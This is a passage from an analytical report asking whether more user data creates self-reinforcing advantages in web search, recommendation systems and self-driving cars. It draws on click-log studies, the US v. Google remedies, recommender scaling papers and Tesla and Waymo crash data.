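Cliqz was tiny, so its experiment doesn't show whether large engines still improve with more searches. A study by He and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, examined hundreds of billions of searches on two large engines. They measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks on a result. The rate was much higher for queries with many past clicks, but a good part of that difference is not due to the extra data. Many people type queries such as "facebook.com", which an engine can answer well even with little data.

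To get round this, the researchers followed the same queries over time. They chose 8,000 queries on one engine and 10,000 on the other that had been rare for three months but collected between 1,000 and 2,000 clicks over the year. Over these queries' first 1,000 clicks, the click-through rate on each engine rose by about two percentage points, from around 70%. About 98% of clicks went to pages the engine had already crawled, and this share stayed constant, so the improvement came mainly from ranking those pages better.

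A difference of two points out of 70 may matter, because the whole gap between a good engine and a usable one may also be small. He and colleagues suppose, only as an illustration, that a newcomer could reach 60% with no user data. Engines would then compete in the range from 60% to 70%, and two or three points would be 20% to 30% of that range. They also think that a major improvement in algorithms could outweigh a larger rival's advantage in data.

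Allcott and colleagues later obtained internal logs from Bing. They sampled 43,991 queries that had not appeared there for a year and followed them through 12 million searches. Their measure was stricter, counting only clicks on the top result. They also accounted for changes over time in who typed each query. Someone who looks up a news event on the first day may want to read about it, but a month later another person may only want to check the date, which they can do without clicking.

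In Bing's logs, click-through rates drifted down as queries aged, but rose when the engine changed the top result. The researchers therefore counted only improvements that came from such changes. They estimated how often people clicked each link when it was at the top, adjusting for the number of earlier searches for the query. They then measured how this estimate rose as searches accumulated and Bing replaced weaker links with better ones. The method assumes that more data on a query can raise clicks only by changing what the engine shows.

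The resulting learning curve is almost exactly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of searches adds roughly half a percentage point to the click-through rate. The researchers assume that Google has 4.28 times as much data as Bing. If Bing had that much data, the share of its searches in which users click the top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

An extra 1,000 searches for every query would help slightly more, raising the rate to 25.0%, because most of the benefit would go to rare queries. New users cannot supply data this evenly, since many of their searches repeat queries for which the engine already has plenty of data.

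Studies of other search logs have found similar gains. Queries in He and colleagues' data gained about two points between about 300 and 1,900 searches, where the curve from Bing predicts 1.5. Schaefer and Sapi's 2023 study of Yahoo's logs found a gain of three to five points between a query's first search and its 5,000th, where the Bing curve predicts 6.1. Both comparisons come from Allcott and colleagues. Schaefer and Sapi also found that an engine learns faster when it can track individual users, as Klein and colleagues report.

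The studies disagree more about how much an engine learns from related queries. He et al. grouped queries that led people to similar pages, and found about 118 million different intentions behind 1.1 billion distinct queries. A further 1,000 searches for related queries predicted a click-through rate about two points higher, although the margin of error ran from almost zero to 4.5 points. Allcott et al. found less of this learning at Bing, where few queries had a similar enough query to help much. Including related queries raised their estimate of how much Google's data would add, from 1.3 points to 1.5.

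These gains come from one engine's existing methods of learning from clicks. A newer method might extract more from the same logs or need fewer of them. Klein and colleagues suggest that large language models, which they describe as a drastic improvement in the algorithm for a given amount of data, might need fewer. None of the logs is recent enough to measure this effect, since even the latest, Bing's, end in January 2023.

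### Do better results attract more users?

The loop continues only if better results bring in more searches. Allcott and colleagues tested this in a spring 2024 field experiment with 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop or laptop computers and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. Before the experiment, 96% of them used Google for most of their searches.

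The researchers offered some of the Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of them switched. For a random half of the people offered the money, the extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary links on every page of Bing's results, putting the worst ones first. After two weeks the payment ended and everyone in the group chose an engine again. If ranking matters to users, those with the reversed links should have been more likely to go back to Google.

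The reversal clearly made Bing worse. People clicked the top link 15.3 percentage points less often, a change about twelve times as large as the improvement Bing would get from Google's data. They also rated Bing lower for relevance and overall quality. Yet the reversal reduced Bing's later share of their searches by an estimated 3.4 points only, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as nine points.

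General reluctance to switch does not explain why the order of the links had so little influence on which engine people chose. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share among Google users to 31% during the two weeks. Of those who were paid to try Bing, 33% kept it when they had to make an active choice without payment. Many people were evidently close to indifferent between the two engines, and trying Bing changed their opinion of it.

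Users' expectations may be part of the reason. Google users apparently expected Bing's links to be about as bad as the reversed ones, so even those who saw the worse version had little reason to be disappointed. Most people who have never tried an engine will not notice when it improves, so their demand will hardly change until something else, such as a new computer with a different default, exposes them to it.

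These two sets of results give a rough estimate of the loop gain, G. The Bing logs imply that 1% more data adds about 0.009 points to the click-through rate on the top result. In the experiment, a 15.3-point drop in that rate lowered Bing's share, which was about a third, by 3.4 points. Bing therefore lost about a tenth of its use, or about 0.7% for each point of click-through. Multiplying 0.009 by 0.7 gives a loop gain of about 0.006. If the reversal really lowered Bing's share by nine points, G would still be below 0.02.

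A gain of 0.006 means the loop adds less than 1% to the progress the engine makes by other means. For G to reach 1, each extra point of click-through would have to roughly triple Bing's use. The estimate applies to people who had just spent two weeks with Bing, and the wider public probably responds less strongly.

In the same paper, Allcott and colleagues got a similar result from a fuller simulation that combined the learning curve with a model of how people choose a search engine. The loop strengthened the effect of other changes on market shares by only about 1%. For example, if everyone knew the true quality of both engines and paid attention to the choice, Bing's share of desktop searches would rise from 11.1% to 24.2% without the loop and to 24.3% with it. Giving Bing all of Google's click and query data would leave Google's share at 88.9%, even assuming the strongest response to quality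 that the experiment allows.

The paper describes this part of its analysis as speculative. The learning curve comes only from new queries, so applying it to very popular ones is extrapolation. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and none of them took part on a phone. The simulation also leaves out word of mouth, which would strengthen the loop, and any reaction by Google, which would probably weaken it. Microsoft supplied the Bing data, and three of the five authors previously worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds.

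Even if the true learning curve were three times as steep as estimated and the true demand response ten times as strong, the loop gain G would be about 0.2, still far below 1. It would be lower still for search as a whole, because most of an engine's new users come from a rival, which then collects less data. The loop may have been much stronger in the early years of web search, which these studies do not cover, because engines differed more in quality and many people had yet to start using one.

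### What the court found about scale

The United States sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had acted anticompetitively to protect a monopoly in search. The case concerned contracts under which Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. The government's argument depended partly on a data loop, in which being the default brings Google more searches and the data from those searches make its results hard to match. Google replied that the benefits of more data diminish quickly.

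The US District Court for the District of Columbia gave user data a larger role than the studies of click logs do. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, the court found that Google uses data from its users at every stage of search. The data help Google decide which sites to crawl and how often, organise its index, keep results up to date and judge relevance. Google also uses the data to run large experiments.

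The studies of new queries measure how an engine reorders pages for a query as searches for it accumulate, so they miss the benefit of having crawled the right pages in the first place. A test by Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, has the same limitation. He retrained only the ranking on less data, which does not remove what users' data have already contributed to the index. The learning curve for everything a search engine does with its data is therefore probably steeper than the one from Bing's logs.

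An engine with more traffic can also test more changes on its users and detect smaller improvements. In the small model of the loop, this would raise g, the rate of progress from research. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because neither the field experiment nor the log studies measured it.

The court's findings on demand agree with the field experiment. According to Allcott and colleagues, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) drew on experiments inside Google suggesting that the company could make its results considerably worse without losing much revenue. So the court could reasonably find that scale improves results while the loop gain stays small. Scale may give Google better answers to rare queries, but most of its users would stay even if results were somewhat worse. On this evidence, Google's huge store of data is more a result of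 its market share than the cause of it.

### Will sharing Google's data help its rivals?

The remedies could provide a much better test, because they would give rivals a large amount of new data at once. According to the court's December 2025 opinion, available from the US Department of Justice, the main remedies require Google to disclose information about its search index, share certain user data, and supply competitors with search results and text advertisements. The court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, to require screens where users choose a search engine, or to ban all payments for default positions.

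Rivals will get less data than Google has. Near Media's *Court Chickens Out, Bigger Pie, Bottom Ad, EU Blinks* describes the index data as a one-time snapshot, which will lose value as the web changes. The user data could be more useful. They include what people typed and clicked, and data behind Glue and RankEmbed, two systems Google uses in search.

Protecting privacy could mean removing some of the most valuable records. In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, the court acknowledged that it would not be easy to anonymise such large datasets while keeping them useful. Rivals most need data on rare queries, which are also the hardest to anonymise because a phrase that only one person types may identify that person. If Google has to remove these queries, rivals will mostly receive data on queries they already handle well.

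The benefit also depends on who receives the data. Bing already has a lot, so it would gain little more than a point on the curve from its own logs. An engine with a hundredth of Bing's data would gain nearly five points, if the curve holds that far down, and that might be enough to get a newcomer over the usefulness threshold. The newcomers may include AI companies, since Google has complained that it would have to share data with firms such as OpenAI, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026).

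A rival with better results would still need people to try it. The field experiment suggests that exposure matters more than ranking, and the court left Google free to pay for default positions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* criticises the remedies on these grounds. Klein and colleagues are more hopeful about data sharing because their evidence is about quality, and quality could improve substantially before many users notice.

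By late 2026 there were still no results to settle the matter. The judgment lasts six years, and most of it was to take effect 180 days after the court entered it, according to PPC Land. In January 2026, Google asked the judge to suspend the data sharing during its appeal, arguing that it could never recover trade secrets once it had revealed them. He refused in May because the request was premature. Sharing was then "still months away", and the government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension (MLex, 2026).

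Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department and a group of states filed notices of appeal in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). They want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July. The department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. No rival is yet known to have improved its results with data obtained under the American order.

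The EU's Digital Markets Act, published in 2022, gives competing search engines the right to ask the largest platforms for data on what their users search for, and this right does not depend on the American appeal.

If competitors do receive the data, the most informative measurement will be the quality of their results for rare queries before and after they receive it. A large improvement would suggest that the log studies underestimate how much more data improves results. A lasting rise in use among people whose default engine had not changed would be evidence that demand responds to quality more than estimated. The low estimate of the loop gain depends mostly on that response being weak.

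## Does more behavioural data keep improving recommendations?

Recommendation systems choose which films, products, advertisements or articles to show each person, and they learn from how people respond. More of this behavioural data keeps improving them, but the returns diminish quickly. Many of the gains that companies have published since 2024 came from larger models or from models that use more of each person's history, neither of which requires new users.

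### How a recommender gets to know people

A typical recommender estimates the probability that a given person will click on, watch or buy a given item. It represents people, items and categories as lists of numbers called embeddings. Training adjusts these numbers until person-item pairs that led to clicks in the logs get high predictions and the others get low ones. Across-user learning means that if many people who watched one film went on to watch another, the system learns to offer the second film to the next person who watches the first. That person's own history then helps the system work out which of these patterns apply to them.

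A new film has no viewers and a new user has no history, so their embeddings contain almost no information. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. Until data arrive, the system has to rely on the item's description or on overall popularity. In effect, each new user and item has its own small threshold, even in a product that passed the usefulness threshold years ago.

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, measured how quickly a system gets past this stage. They ran an experiment from December 2017 to May 2018 on the website of a German news outlet with over 20 million monthly visitors. Each time someone opened the homepage, they saw one of two versions at random. In one, a human editor had ordered all the articles. In the other, an algorithm chose which of the roughly 80 articles on the page appeared fourth, using the reader's past clicks and other readers'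 current clicks. For a reader with no history, it used only other readers' clicks.

The editor's choice drew more clicks from readers with up to three visits on record. The algorithm's choice did better from about the fifth visit, and by the fiftieth it drew 18.5% more clicks than the editor's. Its advantage barely changed after that, although some readers made more than a thousand visits. The average gain was about 4%, because so many visits came from readers with few earlier visits on record.

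These gains come mostly from what the algorithm learns about each reader from that reader's own visits. To see whether a larger readership helped everyone, the researchers compared busy days with quiet ones for readers' first six visits, when the algorithm still depended on other people's clicks. After a busy day, the algorithm's choices drew more clicks from readers with mainstream tastes but essentially no more from readers with unusual tastes, who gained more from each further visit of their own.

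The paper estimates that engagement among mainstream readers rises 6.6% for every 1% more visitors. That rate can't hold over a wide range, since daily readership varied by more than 70%. Busy days may also bring stories that suit mainstream readers, which would raise engagement regardless of what the algorithm has learned. The finding that engagement rises with visitors seems more reliable than the 6.6% figure.

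The experiment measured how recommendations improved with more data, but it could not show whether better recommendations would bring readers back more often, because each reader moved back and forth between the two versions. The researchers estimated that if the whole homepage improved as much as the fourth slot, the extra clicks would earn the outlet about $18,000 a month in advertising. A data scientist to run the system would cost $7,200 a month. A site with fewer than about 47.5 million clicks a month would lose money on the system, so small publishers might never start the feedback loop, even if their readers would like the result.

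Some events have no useful history. The editor did better on days with surprising news, such as turns in Germany's coalition talks or gold medals at the Winter Olympics. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), the published version of the study, calculates that the best combination of editor and algorithm would raise clicks by up to 13%.

### Longer records, more products, fresher data

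Amazon's sales forecasts also improved with more data of one kind and hardly at all with more of another. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, measured how forecast accuracy changed with the number of products, N, and the number of periods for which each product had been on sale, T. In theory, relative forecast errors should shrink at the rate

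1/√N + 1/√T

In the data, longer histories made forecasts more accurate, but adding more products had essentially no effect. The formula may explain why. With a million products and 100 weeks of sales, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.1. Quadrupling the number of products lowers the total by 0.0005, compared with 0.05 for quadrupling the length of the histories.

A data feedback loop can do little to lengthen T, a product's sales history, because two years of sales data take two years to collect, however many people buy the product. The study did not vary the number of customers, which a loop would increase, and it forecast total demand rather than individual choices. Claussen and colleagues also note that Bajari's team acknowledged that its estimate might not be the causal effect of longer histories.

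Old records also lose value, and a programming error at the German news outlet showed how fast this can happen. For the first six days of January 2018, the software kept looking for data from 2017, so the algorithm had no record of readers' clicks since December. Its choices drew 11% fewer clicks than the editor's, and the shortfall grew each day. Readers with long histories were affected less. People's tastes presumably don't change that much in a week, but the system sorted articles into hundreds of narrow categories, some of which probably followed stories that had ended.

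Ordinary text ages much more slowly. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) grouped Reddit posts by date and trained small language models on each group to predict the next word. They tested each model on text from other periods and calculated how much text from the test period would have produced an equally good model. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was only as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current text, a loss of about 9% a year if the rate is steady. On a learning curve that gains 4 points for every tenfold increase in data, halving the data lowers performance by 1.2 points.

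Assuming a steady rate probably overstates the advantage of firms with very large archives. Valavi and colleagues prove that even an infinite amount of outdated data is worth only a finite amount of current data, because the world has changed since the old data was collected. Adding old records can even make a model worse, unless its developers give them less weight. A newcomer with enough recent data could therefore match an incumbent with a huge archive. The experiment used text, though, so its seven-year figure doesn't measure how quickly data on tastes in films or shoes goes out of date.

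### A plateau that a new model broke

In 2022, recommendation models at Meta, the owner of Facebook, seemed to have stopped benefiting from size. Ardalani, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models*, trained click-prediction models of many sizes on between 5 million and 5.12 billion examples. They fitted the prediction error, L, with a power law plus a constant:

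L = α·D^(−β) + γ

D is the number of examples and γ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponent β was about 0.1, so each doubling of the data removes about 7% of the error above γ, and halving that excess error takes roughly a thousand times as much data. The remaining error γ was about 0.98 times the lowest error in the experiments, so unlimited data would have reduced the best model's error by about 2%.

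The error falls slowly as data grows, but small improvements matter in this business. Ten per cent more data would cut the error by about 0.02%, and Meta's engineers treated an improvement of that size as significant in a later study on another dataset.

On the same figures, the loop would matter only if users responded very strongly to small reductions in error. One per cent more data lowers the error by about 0.002%. For the loop gain, G, to reach even 0.1, that reduction would have to raise usage by 0.1%. At that rate, a 1% cut in error would raise usage by about 50%, which seems implausible for a change that few people would notice.

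Adding parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, had almost no effect by then. Ardalani and colleagues call this approach "out of steam" for the design they studied and recommend collecting more data until a better design appears. They also report that between 2019 and 2021, Facebook's recommendation models grew twentyfold in parameters, while their training data grew only 2.4 times.

Two years later, a better design called Wukong appeared. *Wukong* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared it with older designs on a single Meta dataset of 146 billion examples. DLRM, the type of model in the 2022 study, stopped improving beyond 31 billion arithmetic operations per example, while Wukong was still improving past 100 billion. Wukong's error fell by about 0.1% each time the computation quadrupled. Since every model learned from the same records, extra usage data cannot explain the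 difference.

The earlier plateau came from the limits of particular model designs, and partly from engineering problems. Two of the older models became unstable when Zhang and colleagues enlarged them, and a third ran out of memory. So when quality levels off as models grow, the behavioural data may still contain useful information.

But breaking a plateau does not necessarily strengthen the loop. In the 2022 study, the exponent for data was about the same across model sizes. It also cites work on language models in which better designs lowered the whole error curve but hardly changed its exponent. If recommenders behave the same way, a design like Wukong adds to progress from research (g in the small model), but each doubling of data still removes the same percentage of the reducible error.

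Doubling the data may still improve recommendations more than doubling the computation. On the 2022 curve, quadrupling the data from its largest amount would cut the error by about 0.26%, compared with 0.1% for quadrupling Wukong's computation. This comparison is very rough because the datasets and baselines differ. Even if data does help more, a company that already serves billions of people can't quadruple its users, though it can buy four times as many chips.

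### Getting more from the same users

More recent work has mostly confirmed that more computation improves recommendations. *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (Landy, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes large ranking models as improving with computation roughly as a power law, although each design needs its own curve. *Kunlun* (2026) reports that a more efficient design raised the main business metrics of Meta's advertising models by 1.2%, with each added layer helping less than the one before.

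In tests on an advertising system, *LLaTTE* (2026) finds that the largest improvement per unit of computation came from letting the model read a longer record of each person's behaviour. The model gained much less from extra computation when it had only item identification numbers and no information about each item's content.

In *PRISM* (2026), keeping 26 past events per person improved prediction by 0.06%, 76 events by 0.10%, 135 by 0.13% and 240 by 0.17%. Each extra event helped less, but each doubling helped more than the last. Over this range, the gains therefore grow faster than the logarithm in the small model, under which every doubling adds the same amount. In the news experiment, recommendations stopped improving after about 50 visits, perhaps because its simpler algorithm only had to choose a reader's favourite category.

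Much longer histories still help if the model can handle them. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) tested histories of up to 16,384 events. At that length, an earlier design called HSTU had 0.44% less error than the baseline, and the new design had 0.78% less. The new design used 60% less computation in training and 91% less in operation. It also had more layers, so the length of the history doesn't account for the whole gain.

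These results depend on usage data, but mostly on records that a company may already hold. Existing users' histories grow as they stay, and engineers can use these longer histories by storing and processing more data. A new user has no history, but a model trained on other people's long histories may have learned patterns that improve recommendations from the first visit.

Other studies find limits that depend on the task. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) enlarged models while keeping the training data fixed. An offset power law, which adds a constant to the usual formula, fitted all three tasks better than a plain logarithm. Some tasks had more room left for improvement than others, and the one with the lowest accuracy still had a meaningful amount.

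In *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026), language models with more than 4 billion parameters were no better at predicting which items go together than a model of that size. The paper concludes that the patterns were simple enough for a 4-billion-parameter model to learn completely. But the models were trained on each piece of recommendation data six or seven times because there was so little distinct data. A shortage of new examples could therefore also have caused the plateau, and testing larger models would not distinguish between these explanations.

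*OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) varied data and model size and found that the returns to data diminish faster. This means that a developer with a growing budget should increase data faster than model size, because each doubling of data achieves less and it takes more doublings to keep the error from limited data in balance with the error from limited model size. The experiments were small and started from models already trained on other text, so the exact split is uncertain.

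### People cannot click what they never see

The logs record how people responded to what an earlier version of the system showed them, but all these learning curves are calculated as if the logs were a sample of what people like. If the system wrongly predicts that someone dislikes jazz, it stops recommending jazz, and the person has no chance to correct the error.

Suppose a system has shown a new article 20 times and nobody has clicked. If the article's true click rate is 10%, that happens by chance about 12% of the time. The system now always shows an older article instead, because that one has a click rate of 5%. More usage does not fix this kind of error, because another million visitors would add a million records about the older article and none about the better one.

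The usual remedy is deliberate exploration, in which the system sometimes shows items it does not expect to be the best. Even a small share of such views can improve recommendations considerably. Suppose the system sets aside 1% of 100,000 page views and divides them equally between the two articles. The new one gets 500 views and about 50 clicks, which is enough for the system to correct its mistake and double the click rate from then on. If nobody had clicked on the new article, the experiment would have lost about 25 clicks out of 5,000. Real systems have millions of items, so they usually explore where they are most uncertain instead of choosing at random.

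In the German news experiment, the algorithm's recommendations narrowed the range of subjects people read about. Claussen and colleagues measured how concentrated each person's clicks were across broad subjects such as politics, sport and finance. The effect grew as people visited more often, and it was larger for readers whose interests had been narrow before the experiment. The researchers attribute the narrowing mainly to the use of personal data, since recommendations based on other readers' clicks had little effect on variety.

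That is evidence that recommendations change the behaviour the system later learns from, but it does not show that the narrower data made later recommendations worse. The algorithm controlled only one slot and editors chose the rest of the page, so readers kept seeing subjects the algorithm would not have picked. A feed chosen entirely by an algorithm would lack this exploration unless its designers added it.

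This problem also limits what developers can learn from tests on old logs, because the logs contain no responses to items that the previous system never showed. Claussen and colleagues note that the recommenders that do best in such tests can do very poorly in live experiments. Most of the scaling results above measure how well a model predicts recorded behaviour, so they are better evidence about prediction than about what users gain. Kunlun's 1.2% gain is more direct evidence, but it is a gain in business metrics.

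### When more clicks are not better service

A recommender trained on clicks gets better at producing clicks. People may click because an article is useful, or because its headline annoys them or leaves out the one fact they want to know. Time spent is ambiguous too, because it rises both when people enjoy a service and when they can't find what they came for. Chatbot developers face a similar problem if they train on engagement.

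In the news experiment, readers clicked more but read about fewer subjects. Some may have been happy to skip news about sport. The narrowing was weaker among people with more digital skills, and stronger among people with more extreme political views and those who appeared to know less about politics. The researchers worry that these last two groups may miss news that would help them vote or follow public affairs, a loss that clicks do not measure.

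This makes the demand response hard for a forecaster to interpret. If a system learns to hold people's attention, usage rises and more data arrive, just as they would if the product had become more useful. The loop can then strengthen while the quality users care about stays the same or falls. A company would need a measure that the system was not trained to raise to tell the two apart, such as whether people say weeks later that they are glad they watched, bought or read what it recommended.

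## Have more miles made self-driving cars better?

More driving data improves self-driving software, but the number of miles a company has collected has been a poor guide to when its cars could drive with nobody at the wheel. Tesla removed the driver more than five years after its rival Waymo did, and by then it had about 400 times as many miles as Waymo had when it took that step. A car also has to be far better than a search engine or a film recommender before people can stop checking it, because its mistakes can kill people.

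### Two ways to collect miles

Tesla sells a driver-assistance feature, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to people who own its cars. The car steers, brakes and changes lanes using eight cameras, while the owner watches the road and takes over when necessary. Tesla gets its data cheaply because owners pay for the cars and do the supervising. They had driven 1.6 billion miles with FSD by August 2024 (Tesla North, *Tesla FSD Supervised Tops 1.6 Billion Total Miles Driven*, 2024) and 8.2 billion by February 2026 (Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*). The total passed 10 billion that spring, and Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* put the daily rate at about 29 million miles, double the rate in January.

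Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, fitted a much smaller fleet with laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, hired trained safety drivers, and did much of its testing in simulation. According to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads and one year to drive the next 10 million. In 2020, after roughly 20 million miles, it opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix. Tesla began removing the human monitors from its taxis on 22 January 2026, when its customers had driven nearly eight billion miles.

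By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They now give over half a million rides a week, as *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported in November. Tesla's driverless fleet is far smaller but growing fast. Tesla reported a total of 380,000 miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and a million by 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

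On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes that the company did not say whether this includes rides with a human monitor. The driverless total was just under two million at the end of September, so if all 10 million were driverless, the fleet would have driven four times as far in the next two months as in the previous eight.

A driverless service therefore did not require a huge fleet, and having one did not get Tesla there first. Tesla might have taken even longer with fewer miles, but comparing it with Waymo can't settle that, because the two companies differ in much more than fleet size. They use different sensors, and Waymo prepared for particular cities while Tesla wants one system that can drive almost anywhere, a harder goal for which varied data may be more useful. A controlled test would train the same software on different amounts of data and drive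 every version on the same roads, much like the researchers' test of Cliqz's search engine.

### Crash records

Waymo's own analysis of those 270 million miles, which Sataua reports, found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Waymo counts 841 fewer injury crashes, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. If 841 crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less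 often than human drivers*.

Waymo's cars may also have become safer as they drove more miles. Electrek noted that at 127 million miles, the company reported 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. At a tenth of the human rate, those miles would contain the same number of serious crashes as 12.7 million miles of human driving. If the rate over all 270 million miles were a twentieth of the human rate, the total would equal that of 13.5 million miles of human driving, which leaves almost no serious crashes for the later 143 million miles.

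This calculation is fragile because serious crashes are rare, the percentages are rounded, and Waymo's mix of cities has changed. Even if the improvement is real, it may have come from better software design or new hardware instead of data. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so results from its older miles may not apply to the cars on the road today.

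Tesla's record is harder to interpret. The company reports one major collision for every 5.3 million miles with FSD on, against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, a ratio of eight to one. The gap is much smaller when FSD is compared with other Teslas. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports a rate of major collisions 40% to 69% lower with FSD than in Teslas that people drive themselves with features such as automatic braking, depending on the type of road, which makes FSD roughly two or three times better.

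Even this comparison probably makes FSD look safer than it is, because owners choose when to use it. If they switch it off before an icy junction, any crash there counts as a manual-driving crash. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic or time of day, and describes the results as associations, not causal estimates. It also acknowledges, when explaining its figure for the average driver, that differences in how crashes are recorded could skew the comparison in either direction. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman concluded that none of the headline claims in Tesla's November 2025 report withstand scrutiny.

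If more miles were making Tesla's FSD safer, its crash rate should fall over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) argues that it has risen. Motorhead, a critic of the company, counted reports to the federal road-safety regulator of crashes in which airbags deployed while Tesla's driver assistance was in use. In the first nine months of 2026, these reports rose 186% from a year earlier on ordinary roads and 160% on highways. Over roughly the same period, the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%. City driving is harder, so this shift could raise the overall crash rate even if the software improved on every kind of road. The shift can't explain the increase on highways, but a rise of about 160% in highway miles driven with FSD could.

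Motorhead also reports 24 crashes in Tesla's driverless taxis through September, in nearly two million miles. That is about 12 per million miles, but this rate isn't comparable with Waymo's 1.28, because the crash reports include very minor bumps that the insurers' study may leave out. Tesla's new two-seat taxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened in driverless service at about 8 kilometres an hour or less, and the two that caused injuries were in high-speed tests with a driver.

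Driverless crashes rose in August and September, which Motorhead presents as a deterioration, but the fleet's mileage rose faster. The taxis had nine crashes in perhaps half a million driverless miles by the end of July, and 15 in the next million and a half, so the rate per mile fell by almost half. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in eight, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement.

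People also do some of the driving in Tesla's taxis. A remote operator was steering in five of their crashes, three of them since January, usually because the car had stopped and could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another driverless-taxi company. Waymo also has remote staff, but they send the car guidance and don't steer it.

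### Waymo's learning curve

The closest thing to a published learning curve for driving comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo researchers. They trained models that work much like language models but predict movements instead of words. Given five seconds of recorded traffic, the road layout and the traffic lights, each model predicts the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users, which can be drivers, pedestrians, cyclists or the Waymo car itself.

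The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on seven budgets of computation that spanned a factor of more than 100. For each budget, C, they looked for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training examples, D, that gave the lowest prediction error. The best choices grew as

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

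With ten times as much computation, a developer should therefore use about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, so they needed far more data for their size. The researchers suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a dataset must be large to contain enough examples of anything other than driving straight ahead.

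Prediction error fell as a power law at first and then began to flatten. A power law plus a constant fitted the results much better than a power law alone. The constant might represent unpredictable human behaviour, in which case more data would not reduce it. But Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely that their data set was too small, its examples overlapped too much, and the models received too little detail about each scene. As with Meta's recommenders, a plateau in one design does not show that more data can no longer help.

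The gains carried over to simulated driving. The researchers gave each model a route and let it control a simulated car for 30 seconds, choosing a new action ten times a second. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled much farther or less far than the human driver had in the same situation. Models trained with more computation failed less often. This is encouraging, because earlier studies had often found that better prediction did not lead to better driving. But it doesn't show how much safer the larger models would be on a real road, particularly since a car could fail the test just by being much slower than a person.

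All 5.6 million miles in the study came from safety drivers whom Waymo paid to drive by hand, so in this report's terms the miles were seed data, not data from the deployment loop. The study also increased data, computation and model size together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of extra miles.

A small fleet can also learn from the traffic around it. When the researchers removed the Waymo car's own path from the training data, the models still learned to predict how the car would move. They learned as much from ten miles of watching other road users as from two or three miles of demonstration by the safety driver. But the same cars recorded both kinds of data, so video from other sources might be less useful.

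Tesla's fleet drives 5.6 million miles in less than five hours. If the number of miles were the main constraint, Tesla should have an overwhelming lead by now.

### Useful miles become rare

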